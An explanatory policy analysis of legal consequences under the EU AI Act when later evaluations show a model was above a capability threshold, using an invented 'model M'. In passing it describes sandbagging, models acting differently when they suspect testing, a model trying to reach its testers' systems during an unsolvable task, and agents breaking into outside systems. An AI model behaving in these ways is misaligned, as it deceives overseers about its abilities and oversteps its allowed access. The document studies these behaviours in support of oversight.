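# Legal consequences when later testing shows an AI model was above a capability threshold

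## How a model comes to be treated as below a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which an AI model's developer has stricter legal duties. The developer may have to give regulators little more than documentation for a model below the threshold, but may have to test a model above it for dangerous uses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Union and some US states have rules that work this way or nearly so. The rules are meant to address the risk that the most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could act in ways that people can no longer control.

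Such a rule is hard to apply because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. The dependable way to find out is to give the model tasks and see how it performs. Suppose the developer does this, gets a low score and releases the model in the lighter legal class. Nine months later, someone else runs a better test on the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model) and gets a high score. The model has not changed, so the classification was wrong from the start, or at least looks wrong now, and customers and regulators have relied on it in the meantime.

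### What a capability test measures

In a capability test, which researchers usually call an evaluation, a tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule. A score such as 22% depends a good deal on how the test was set up, even though it looks like a property of the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks evaluations down into parts, several of which are separate from the model's weights: the way a prompt frames each question, the tools the model can use, the settings that control randomness, and the inference budget, meaning how much text the model may produce or how many queries the tester may make.

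The number of attempts allowed can by itself change a model's score substantially. If a model solves a certain kind of task one time in five, its expected score is 20% when testers allow a single attempt. If they allow five independent attempts and count the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both scores are correct, and which one matters depends on the intended use. An attacker who can check his own results can retry after a failure, so the five-attempt score is more relevant to him.

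Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers, lists the usual methods: more computing time during the test, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it work in steps), tools, further training and better prompts. It calls for developers to match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model. It also calls for giving testers enough time, at least 20 business days for most risks, and enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, since a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test it could pass.

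The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of eight developers with this standard. The measures it records include flexible text-length limits in cyber tests and five-attempt scoring in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

A test score is closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than to a measurement of it. A model that scores 22% can do at least that well under the test conditions, and might score 40% or 60% under better ones. Scores can also overstate ability, for instance when the test questions have leaked into the training data. But a test run honestly but in a hurry tends to underestimate ability, so its results can wrongly suggest that a model lacks an ability it has.

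### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold does not depend on testers' skill. It is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two numbers is one operation. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Developers can estimate a model's total before training starts because they have to reserve the hardware in advance.

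Compute is only a proxy for ability, though. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Recital 111* describes it as one of several relevant approximations. The count includes compute used to build up a model before deployment, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not compute later used by users to run it. An outsider who finds a better prompt, or lets the model work longer on each question, can raise its score a great deal without changing the compute figure. This is why contradicting results (later tests indicating that a below-threshold finding was wrong) are a much bigger problem for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds.

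A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and governments. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the stricter duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the threshold stays where it is, more developers will have models above it that are well behind the leading ones, and they will have good reason to argue that those models should be treated as below it.

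### The EU rule in outline

The AI Act combines the two kinds of threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose AI model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a "systemic-risk model") if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Compute is therefore evidence of capability, and a developer can try to rebut it.

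*Article 3* of the same consolidated text defines high-impact capabilities without a score, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever the leading developers release a more capable model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. The Guidelines do not bind developers, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission bases its enforcement. Under them, a model enters the stricter class at the moment it meets the condition. On a literal reading, a model with high-impact capabilities is in that class even if nobody has measured them.

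Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. *Article 51* makes them sufficient on its face, and the Commission reads it that way, subject to an exception that the provider has to prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act separately defines systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market. On that reading, someone would still have to show the risk after a later test found high-impact capabilities. The wording favours the Commission, and I think the exception strengthens its case, because the exception would have little purpose if capabilities alone were not sufficient. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

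### What the stricter class requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source releases. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission summarises in its published answers on the guidelines:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
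- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

A model above the threshold also loses the open-source relief. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, so a developer whose model is found to be below the threshold now has lower compliance costs and less exposure to fines.

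### Where a below-threshold finding has legal weight

The most formal finding that a model is below the threshold comes from a successful rebuttal. A provider whose model reaches the compute line must notify the European Commission within two weeks. *Article 52*, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets the provider attach arguments that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It can do so by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and it bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers,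 because the underlying risk still needs managing.

The Article 55 duties continue to apply after the provider files its arguments, until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts them. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and the Commission may reverse its decision.

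The Code's demanding elicitation standard addresses developers whose models are already in the stricter class. The guidelines set no comparable standard for the scores in a rebuttal, which is the document used to take a model out of that class, so a provider cannot learn from them how hard it must try to elicit its model's capabilities before reporting a low score. This gap is narrower in practice, because the evaluation duty continues until the rebuttal is accepted and the Commission can reject thin evidence.

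A model under the compute line is treated as below the capability threshold until the Commission decides otherwise, even if no authority has examined it. The Commission can place such a model in the stricter class by a decision called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. On the Commission's current reading, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify, so the developer does not have to report a surprising test score.

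*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute threshold. The paper's grounds are that ESM3 is at the state of the art in its field and could help with certain stages of making a biological weapon. It is open to argument whether a model that excels in one field can match the capabilities of the most advanced *general-purpose* models, but the example shows that a low compute figure proves little about whether a model is below the capability threshold.

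Developers also make below-threshold findings themselves, under their own safety frameworks. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to state which safeguards each tier would require. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. So a model can be in the EU's stricter class and still benefit from a finding that it is below a higher tier, such as one for help with cyber-attacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

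Other parts of the Code depend on smaller findings of the same sort. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can skip outside evaluators if its model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light-weight benchmarks and meets some further conditions. Both exemptions depend on comparing scores, so a later, better test could undermine either one.

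### Model M

In an invented case, model M took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the EU's compute threshold, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Its developer, which has a worldwide annual turnover of €3 billion, rebuts the presumption with a benchmark score far below those of the leading models. For simplicity, the Commission assesses and accepts the rebuttal on day 0, and the developer releases M the same day.

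| Day | Event | Model M's score | Leading models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Commission accepts the rebuttal and the developer releases the model | 22% | 50% |
| 270 | Outsiders publish a new result from the same weights | 55% | 80% |
| 330 | The regulator confirms the outsiders' result | 55% | not remeasured |

The outsiders' score of 55% is two and a half times the developer's. It is above the 50% that the leading models scored on day 0, but well below what they score on day 270. If M could always have reached 55%, it was among the most advanced models when the Commission accepted the rebuttal, but no longer was by the time anyone noticed. Under the guidelines, the Commission judges a rebuttal by the state of the field at notification, so 50% is the natural comparison for the original decision, though not obviously for a new decision on day 330.

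If the facts had been slightly different, M would have reached the market by another route. At 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have needed no rebuttal as long as it was not designated. If the developer's own framework had set a tier at 50%, M's 22% would have put it below that tier too.

The first question is whether the new result is right. The outside testers may have drawn out an ability the model already had, their test may have leaked into the training data, or they may have added the ability through further training. If the result stands, the next question is whether it counts from day 0, day 270, day 330, or the date of some later decision. That date determines whether the developer spent most of a year in breach of duties it did not know it had. The last question is how long the developer gets to comply, since a full risk assessment takes at least several weeks.

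Whether the developer was at fault is a separate question from M's status. A score of 22% could come from careful work with the best methods of the day, a rushed test, or a developer that preferred not to test too thoroughly, and the score alone does not show which. The regulator must also decide whether M stays on the market while the developer comes into compliance, though that decision will have little effect if others already have copies of the weights. If someone used M to cause harm during those 330 days, a court may have to decide who pays for it.

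## Why later tests find more than earlier ones

People can often make a finished model perform much better without training a new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques available at the time, such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and picking the best. To compare results across different tests, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". This gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute it would take to reach the same score without the technique.

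Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's scores as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

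A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26, but only on the tasks that the technique helps with. The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results. Many of the techniques are now routine, so they would not surprise testers today. More recent experiments better show what testers still miss.

### Token budgets and scaffolds

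Much of the recent evidence concerns token budgets, which cap how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write on one task. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on a study with the security company Irregular. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about a further 8% of AISI's hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggested that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold.

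AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI gave the longest task in the suite as 12 hours in May 2026. AISI also pointed to MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on that test and made progress that earlier models could not.

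Larger token budgets do not always improve results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
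| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

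The two software tests gained little because their usual token budgets were already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens, performance on them rose by about 25% as the budget increased to 10 million. HealthBench scores stayed flat even with more than 600 times the usual budget.

The gains also depend on feedback. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so the higher figure is more relevant to cyber risk. Someone trying to grow a pathogen gets slow and unreliable feedback, so extra tokens may help less with that task.

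Scaffolds can matter as much as token budgets. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks such as finding information online and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold. The gap was 14 points when Starace treated runs spoiled by a software fault as failures, and GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. The simplest scaffold also came with a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also cites an earlier study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

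METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no such effect. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and neither scaffold did significantly better than METR's own general-purpose ones. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. These findings probably differ from Starace's because a careful first test leaves less for later testers to find. METR adjusts its set-up on a small group of practice tasks before the real test, while Starace used an unmodified default as his baseline and ran all his models with their reasoning mode off.

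A technique's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tested how well 28 models propose scientific ideas, with and without tools. Tools lowered the weakest quarter's average score by 0.18 points and raised the strongest quarter's by 0.76. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models do more with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can miss more of models' capability as they improve.

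### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

None of these experiments can show how much ability remains hidden after good elicitation, because nobody knows the model's true maximum. Researchers address this by suppressing a skill on purpose. They might train a "password-locked" model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a secret word. Since they know how well the model performed before the skill was suppressed, they can measure how much of it an elicitation method recovers.

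*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) applied this approach to two common, low-effort methods, showing the model solved examples and writing the beginning of its answer for it. Used alone, these methods sometimes lowered scores further. Results improved on every model and benchmark when the researchers also switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads often made results worse. The selective method also worked on password-locked models without using the password.

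A low score after ordinary elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A better elicitation method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. It is also unclear how well results from models deliberately locked to hide an ability apply to models that underperform for other reasons.

Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes checking whether the original model already produces the behaviour when testers sample it many more times. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 200 attempts have about an 87% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Training that makes those successes common can seem to have created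 a new skill when it has only made an existing one more reliable. A regulator using this check would still have to decide how many attempts are reasonable, since an ability that appears once in ten million tries is of little use.

### Two ratings that changed

In April 2026, no model that AISI tested could finish "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated power plant. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck partway. On 13 May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts (Crosley, *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*). AISI, a public body, seems at first sight to have underrated the model and corrected itself within weeks.

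AISI's May result came from a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the weights, than the April result. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that Anthropic supplied two checkpoints and that the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated networks. The checkpoints had the same name but different weights, so the May result does not show that the April one was wrong. Anyone comparing two scores for the "same" model has to establish first that the weights are identical.

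METR's correction of 3 March 2026 lowered models' ratings, although their weights had not changed. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that predicts a model's success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a statistical adjustment that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction in its public update log.

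The change was small compared with the existing uncertainty. In January, METR (2026) had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 20% cut would lower the estimate to about 3 hours 51 minutes. If a law had set its threshold at four hours, that cut would have moved the model below it, although the data had never been precise enough to show which side the model was on.

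### Five causes of a contradicting result

The developer's fault depends on why the new score is higher. A capability was *present* at release if the released weights could produce it under some set-up. It was *discoverable* if a competent tester would have found it with the methods, tools and budgets available at the time. Presence matters for which legal class the model belonged in, and discoverability matters for whether the developer is to blame.

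| Cause | Present on day 0? | Discoverable on day 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing by the standards of the day | Yes | Yes |
| Methods invented later | Yes, if they only bring out what the weights can do | No |
| New tools around the model | In part, since the ability may belong to the model and tools together | Only if the tools existed or were easy to build |
| A model that underperformed in the test | Yes | Depends on the methods for exposing it |
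| An error in the new test | Not shown | No |

**Weak testing** is the clearest case for blaming the developer, provided someone can establish what the standards were at the time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation but gives no technical definition of it. Public guidance fills part of the gap. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 and its token-budget results in March 2026. A developer that capped a hacking test at 2 million tokens in January 2026 was following common practice, but one that used the same cap in June was ignoring published evidence.

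Five of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) mentioned no elicitation methods, though they may have used some. Bugs in the original test also count as weak testing. When METR compared scaffolds, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It noticed this because someone read the transcripts of surprising failures, which any developer could have done.

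**Methods invented later** give the developer its best excuse, since nobody can use a technique before it exists. But the excuse has limits, because developers have known since at least 2023 that scores tend to rise after release, even if they cannot know which technique will raise them. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. A developer that left no such margin could have foreseen the general problem, even if it could not have discovered the particular ability.

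**New tools** are harder to classify. If outsiders connect a model to a specialised protein-design program and the program does the difficult step, the high score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. Testers can check this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model. If it scores nearly as well, the tools account for most of the score. If the tools don't raise its score, the stronger model is contributing an ability that the original test missed. Leaving the tools out was a weakness in the original test if they were already on sale on day 0.

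A model can **underperform** on a test without its developer intending it, because some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's review of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how behaviour changed. The 43% figure also does not measure how far scores on capability tests fall. A developer that trained its model to fail would plainly be at fault, while the fault of any other developer would depend on whether it looked for underperformance with the methods available.

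**An error in the new test** means the original finding may have been right. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may only be repeating memorised answers, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes. Models can also get around a test. AISI once accidentally set an unsolvable hacking task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. If it had obtained the answer that way, an automatic scorer could have recorded a success. METR reduces this risk by having people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result. It is also an error to present a score from altered weights as the released model's score, unless the alteration only brought out capabilities the model already had.

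### What could explain model M's result

The outside testers used the same weights as M's developer, so a newer checkpoint cannot explain the rise from 22% to 55%, but more attempts might. If M had a 22% chance of solving every task, three independent attempts would give an expected score of 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%. Real models' chances vary more from task to task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest only some of the time. Extra attempts help mainly with tasks that a model solves some of the time, so they would not raise M's score if it always solved the same 22% of tasks and never any others.

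A larger token budget could also explain M's extra 33 points. In AISI's illustration, the score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, 33 points would take about six doublings, raising the budget 70-fold from 2 million tokens per attempt to 140 million. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. If costs rise in proportion, M's runs would cost about $28 each, and running 100 tasks five times each would cost $14,000. A company with a turnover of €3 billion could easily have paid that on day 0. If the outsiders only raised the token budget, and the evidence for large budgets was already public when M's developer ran its test, the cause was weak testing.

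Even then, the new score may not show that M had matched the leading models. Those models scored 50% on day 0 under the old set-up, which the outsiders changed. If the leading models also had a 50% chance on every task, three attempts would have raised their score to about 88%, still far ahead of M. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets for this reason. The regulator could reply that the Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and 50% was the recorded score. But unless it reran those models under the new set-up, it would be comparing M's best performance with their ordinary performance.

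Suppose instead that the outsiders used a technique first published on day 200. In that case the capability was present but not discoverable, and the argument would be about whether the developer's margin was large enough. M's first score was 28 points below the leaders'. That is nearly twice the largest average gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured from bigger budgets, and the same as the gap that Starace found between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer could have thought 28 points was enough, though not with much confidence.

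If the outsiders' questions had been in M's training data, the 22% could still be the better measure of its ability. Repeating the test on day 330 would not reveal the mistake, because M would score 55% again if it had memorised the answers. The regulator would need questions that were not in M's training data.

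## How a contradicting result is reported and checked

A regulator has to learn that someone has got a higher score from a model before it can retest it. The EU has several channels for reporting such a result, but most are for models already in the stricter class or for people with a professional tie to the developer. These channels are poorly suited to Model M, because outsiders found the new result and the Commission had accepted that M was below the threshold.

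### What the developer has to report

The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) has the most detailed rule. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report, which justifies why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing time per task, and material improvements in evaluation methods. A developer may therefore have to update its report because others have found better ways to test, even if it hasn't changed the model. A technique that more than doubled M's score might give every signatory a reason to recheck its own reports.

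The signatory has no fixed deadline for finishing the update, but should do so within a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for it. Measure 7.7 then gives it five business days to share the update with the AI Office, counted from the day the update is "confirmed", meaning that it has the approvals the company's own governance rules require. If a company learns of a result on day 270, runs new tests and approves the rewritten report on day 320, it has until day 327 to share it. If its board doesn't approve the report until day 400, the five days start then, and the AI Office would have to argue that the earlier delay was unreasonable.

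The developer may also learn of a result well before the public does. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, and promise not to retaliate against those who publish findings and follow some basic rules. A signatory can delay publication for 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, so a result published on day 270 could have reached the developer around day 228.

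None of these rules covers M. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a systemic-risk model, so M has no Model Report to update. Its developer has only the duty that comes with an accepted rebuttal, which is to notify the Commission again if the facts change or the original information proves deficient. A new score from unchanged weights fits the second ground better. The Commission's better argument is that the information was incomplete, because it left out what M could do with good elicitation. If the Commission instead called the information incorrect, the developer could reply that M did score 22% under the conditions it reported.

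### Channels for everyone else

Someone inside the company can report a contradicting result directly to the AI Office. The office opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. For example, an engineer who had seen M score 50% internally before the company filed 22% could report the difference. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people can answer follow-up questions anonymously. This helps with test results because a first report will rarely contain enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. Legal protection for the tool's users began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted when the tool opened.

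Since 31 July 2026, companies that build products on someone else's model have had their own way to complain to the European Commission. They must identify themselves and give reasons. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, so it does not cover Article 52, which governs notification and rebuttals. A customer who thinks M is in the wrong class would have to complain that M's developer is neglecting its Article 55 duties. The developer would answer that it has no such duties because M is below the threshold.

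A university lab that measures a score of 55% for M can use neither route. A third tool is open to anyone, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as being for complaints about AI systems, meaning products built on models. The lab can publish its result or write to the AI Office, and the Commission can then act on its own initiative.

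It could also try to interest the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. M fits the second ground. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may respond by using its investigative powers, but the alert itself does not reclassify the model.

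### The regulator's own check

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and may use formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a request to state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for misleading answers. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. In M's case, the Commission could ask for the prompts, token budgets and transcripts behind the 22%, along with any higher scores that the developer left out. It could also ask about the training data, to check whether it contained the outsiders' questions.

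The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was headed "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Article 91 requires the provider to answer, whereas in EU competition law a company can decline a "simple" request without being in breach. Borak (2026) reported for MLex, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

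The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. None of these reports mentions a disputed capability score, so they give little guidance on how the Commission would handle M.

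Article 92 lets the Commission test a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if information requests have not settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground covers only models already in the systemic-risk class. Since M is officially outside that class, the Commission would have to rely on the compliance ground and argue that it must test M to find out whether the Article 55 duties apply. M's developer would find this argument harder to contest after an alert from the panel, because Article 90 then allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter the alert raised.

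Articles 2 to 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, set terms of access that favour the regulator. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and at least the access that the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't cut a test short. The provider must also remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. With the weights, testers could fine-tune M or switch off parts of it. These methods have recovered hidden abilities in experiments and are impossible through an ordinary public interface.

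The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, because the provider could otherwise train the model on the test questions or see which dangerous abilities the testers were looking for. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, after checking their ownership, funding and any contracts with providers over at least the past 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

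The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request in August. Pisonero Hernández gave a slightly different count of 40 people working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

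M's timetable is therefore optimistic. Suppose the developer takes 15 business days to answer questions, the Commission needs 10 to arrange access, and testing takes the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. Even if staff can start at once, that adds up to nine weeks, or 63 calendar days, slightly more than the 60 between the outsiders' publication and the regulator's confirmation. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish.

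### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof depends on how much compute went into the model. M is over the compute threshold, so the burden fell on its developer. For a model under the threshold, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a systemic-risk model.

The accepted rebuttal complicates this, because the Act does not say who has to prove what when the Commission reconsiders a rebuttal it has accepted. On the most natural reading, the Commission must first justify reopening its own decision, for example by showing that the 22% gave a substantially incomplete picture. Once it has, the presumption applies again and the developer has to prove its case afresh. On this reading, the Commission has to prove only that the old evidence no longer supports the exemption, not that M matches the leading models.

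The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the developer a right to be heard before the Commission takes an individual measure against it. The Implementing Regulation gives detailed rules for this right only in proceedings that may end in a fine, where the developer gets at least 21 days to respond in writing and can see the Commission's file. For other measures, Article 94 of the Act applies a rule from EU product-safety law that gives the developer at least 10 working days, except in urgent cases. If that rule covers designations, as seems likely, and the hearing starts when the regulator confirms the result on day 330, the Commission could designate M no earlier than about day 344.

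A hearing is of little use if the developer can't see how the European Commission tested the model, but handing over the test questions would spoil them for later tests. In fine proceedings, the Commission can handle this by showing the full file only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must keep it confidential. The Regulation has no such arrangement for designations, though the Commission could offer one voluntarily.

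A 1991 judgment of the Court of Justice suggests that such details can decide a case. A Munich university had imported an electron microscope from Japan, and the Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty because it considered a European instrument equivalent. The Court declared the decision invalid because the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. Designating M would similarly involve judging whether one complex piece of technology is equivalent to another.

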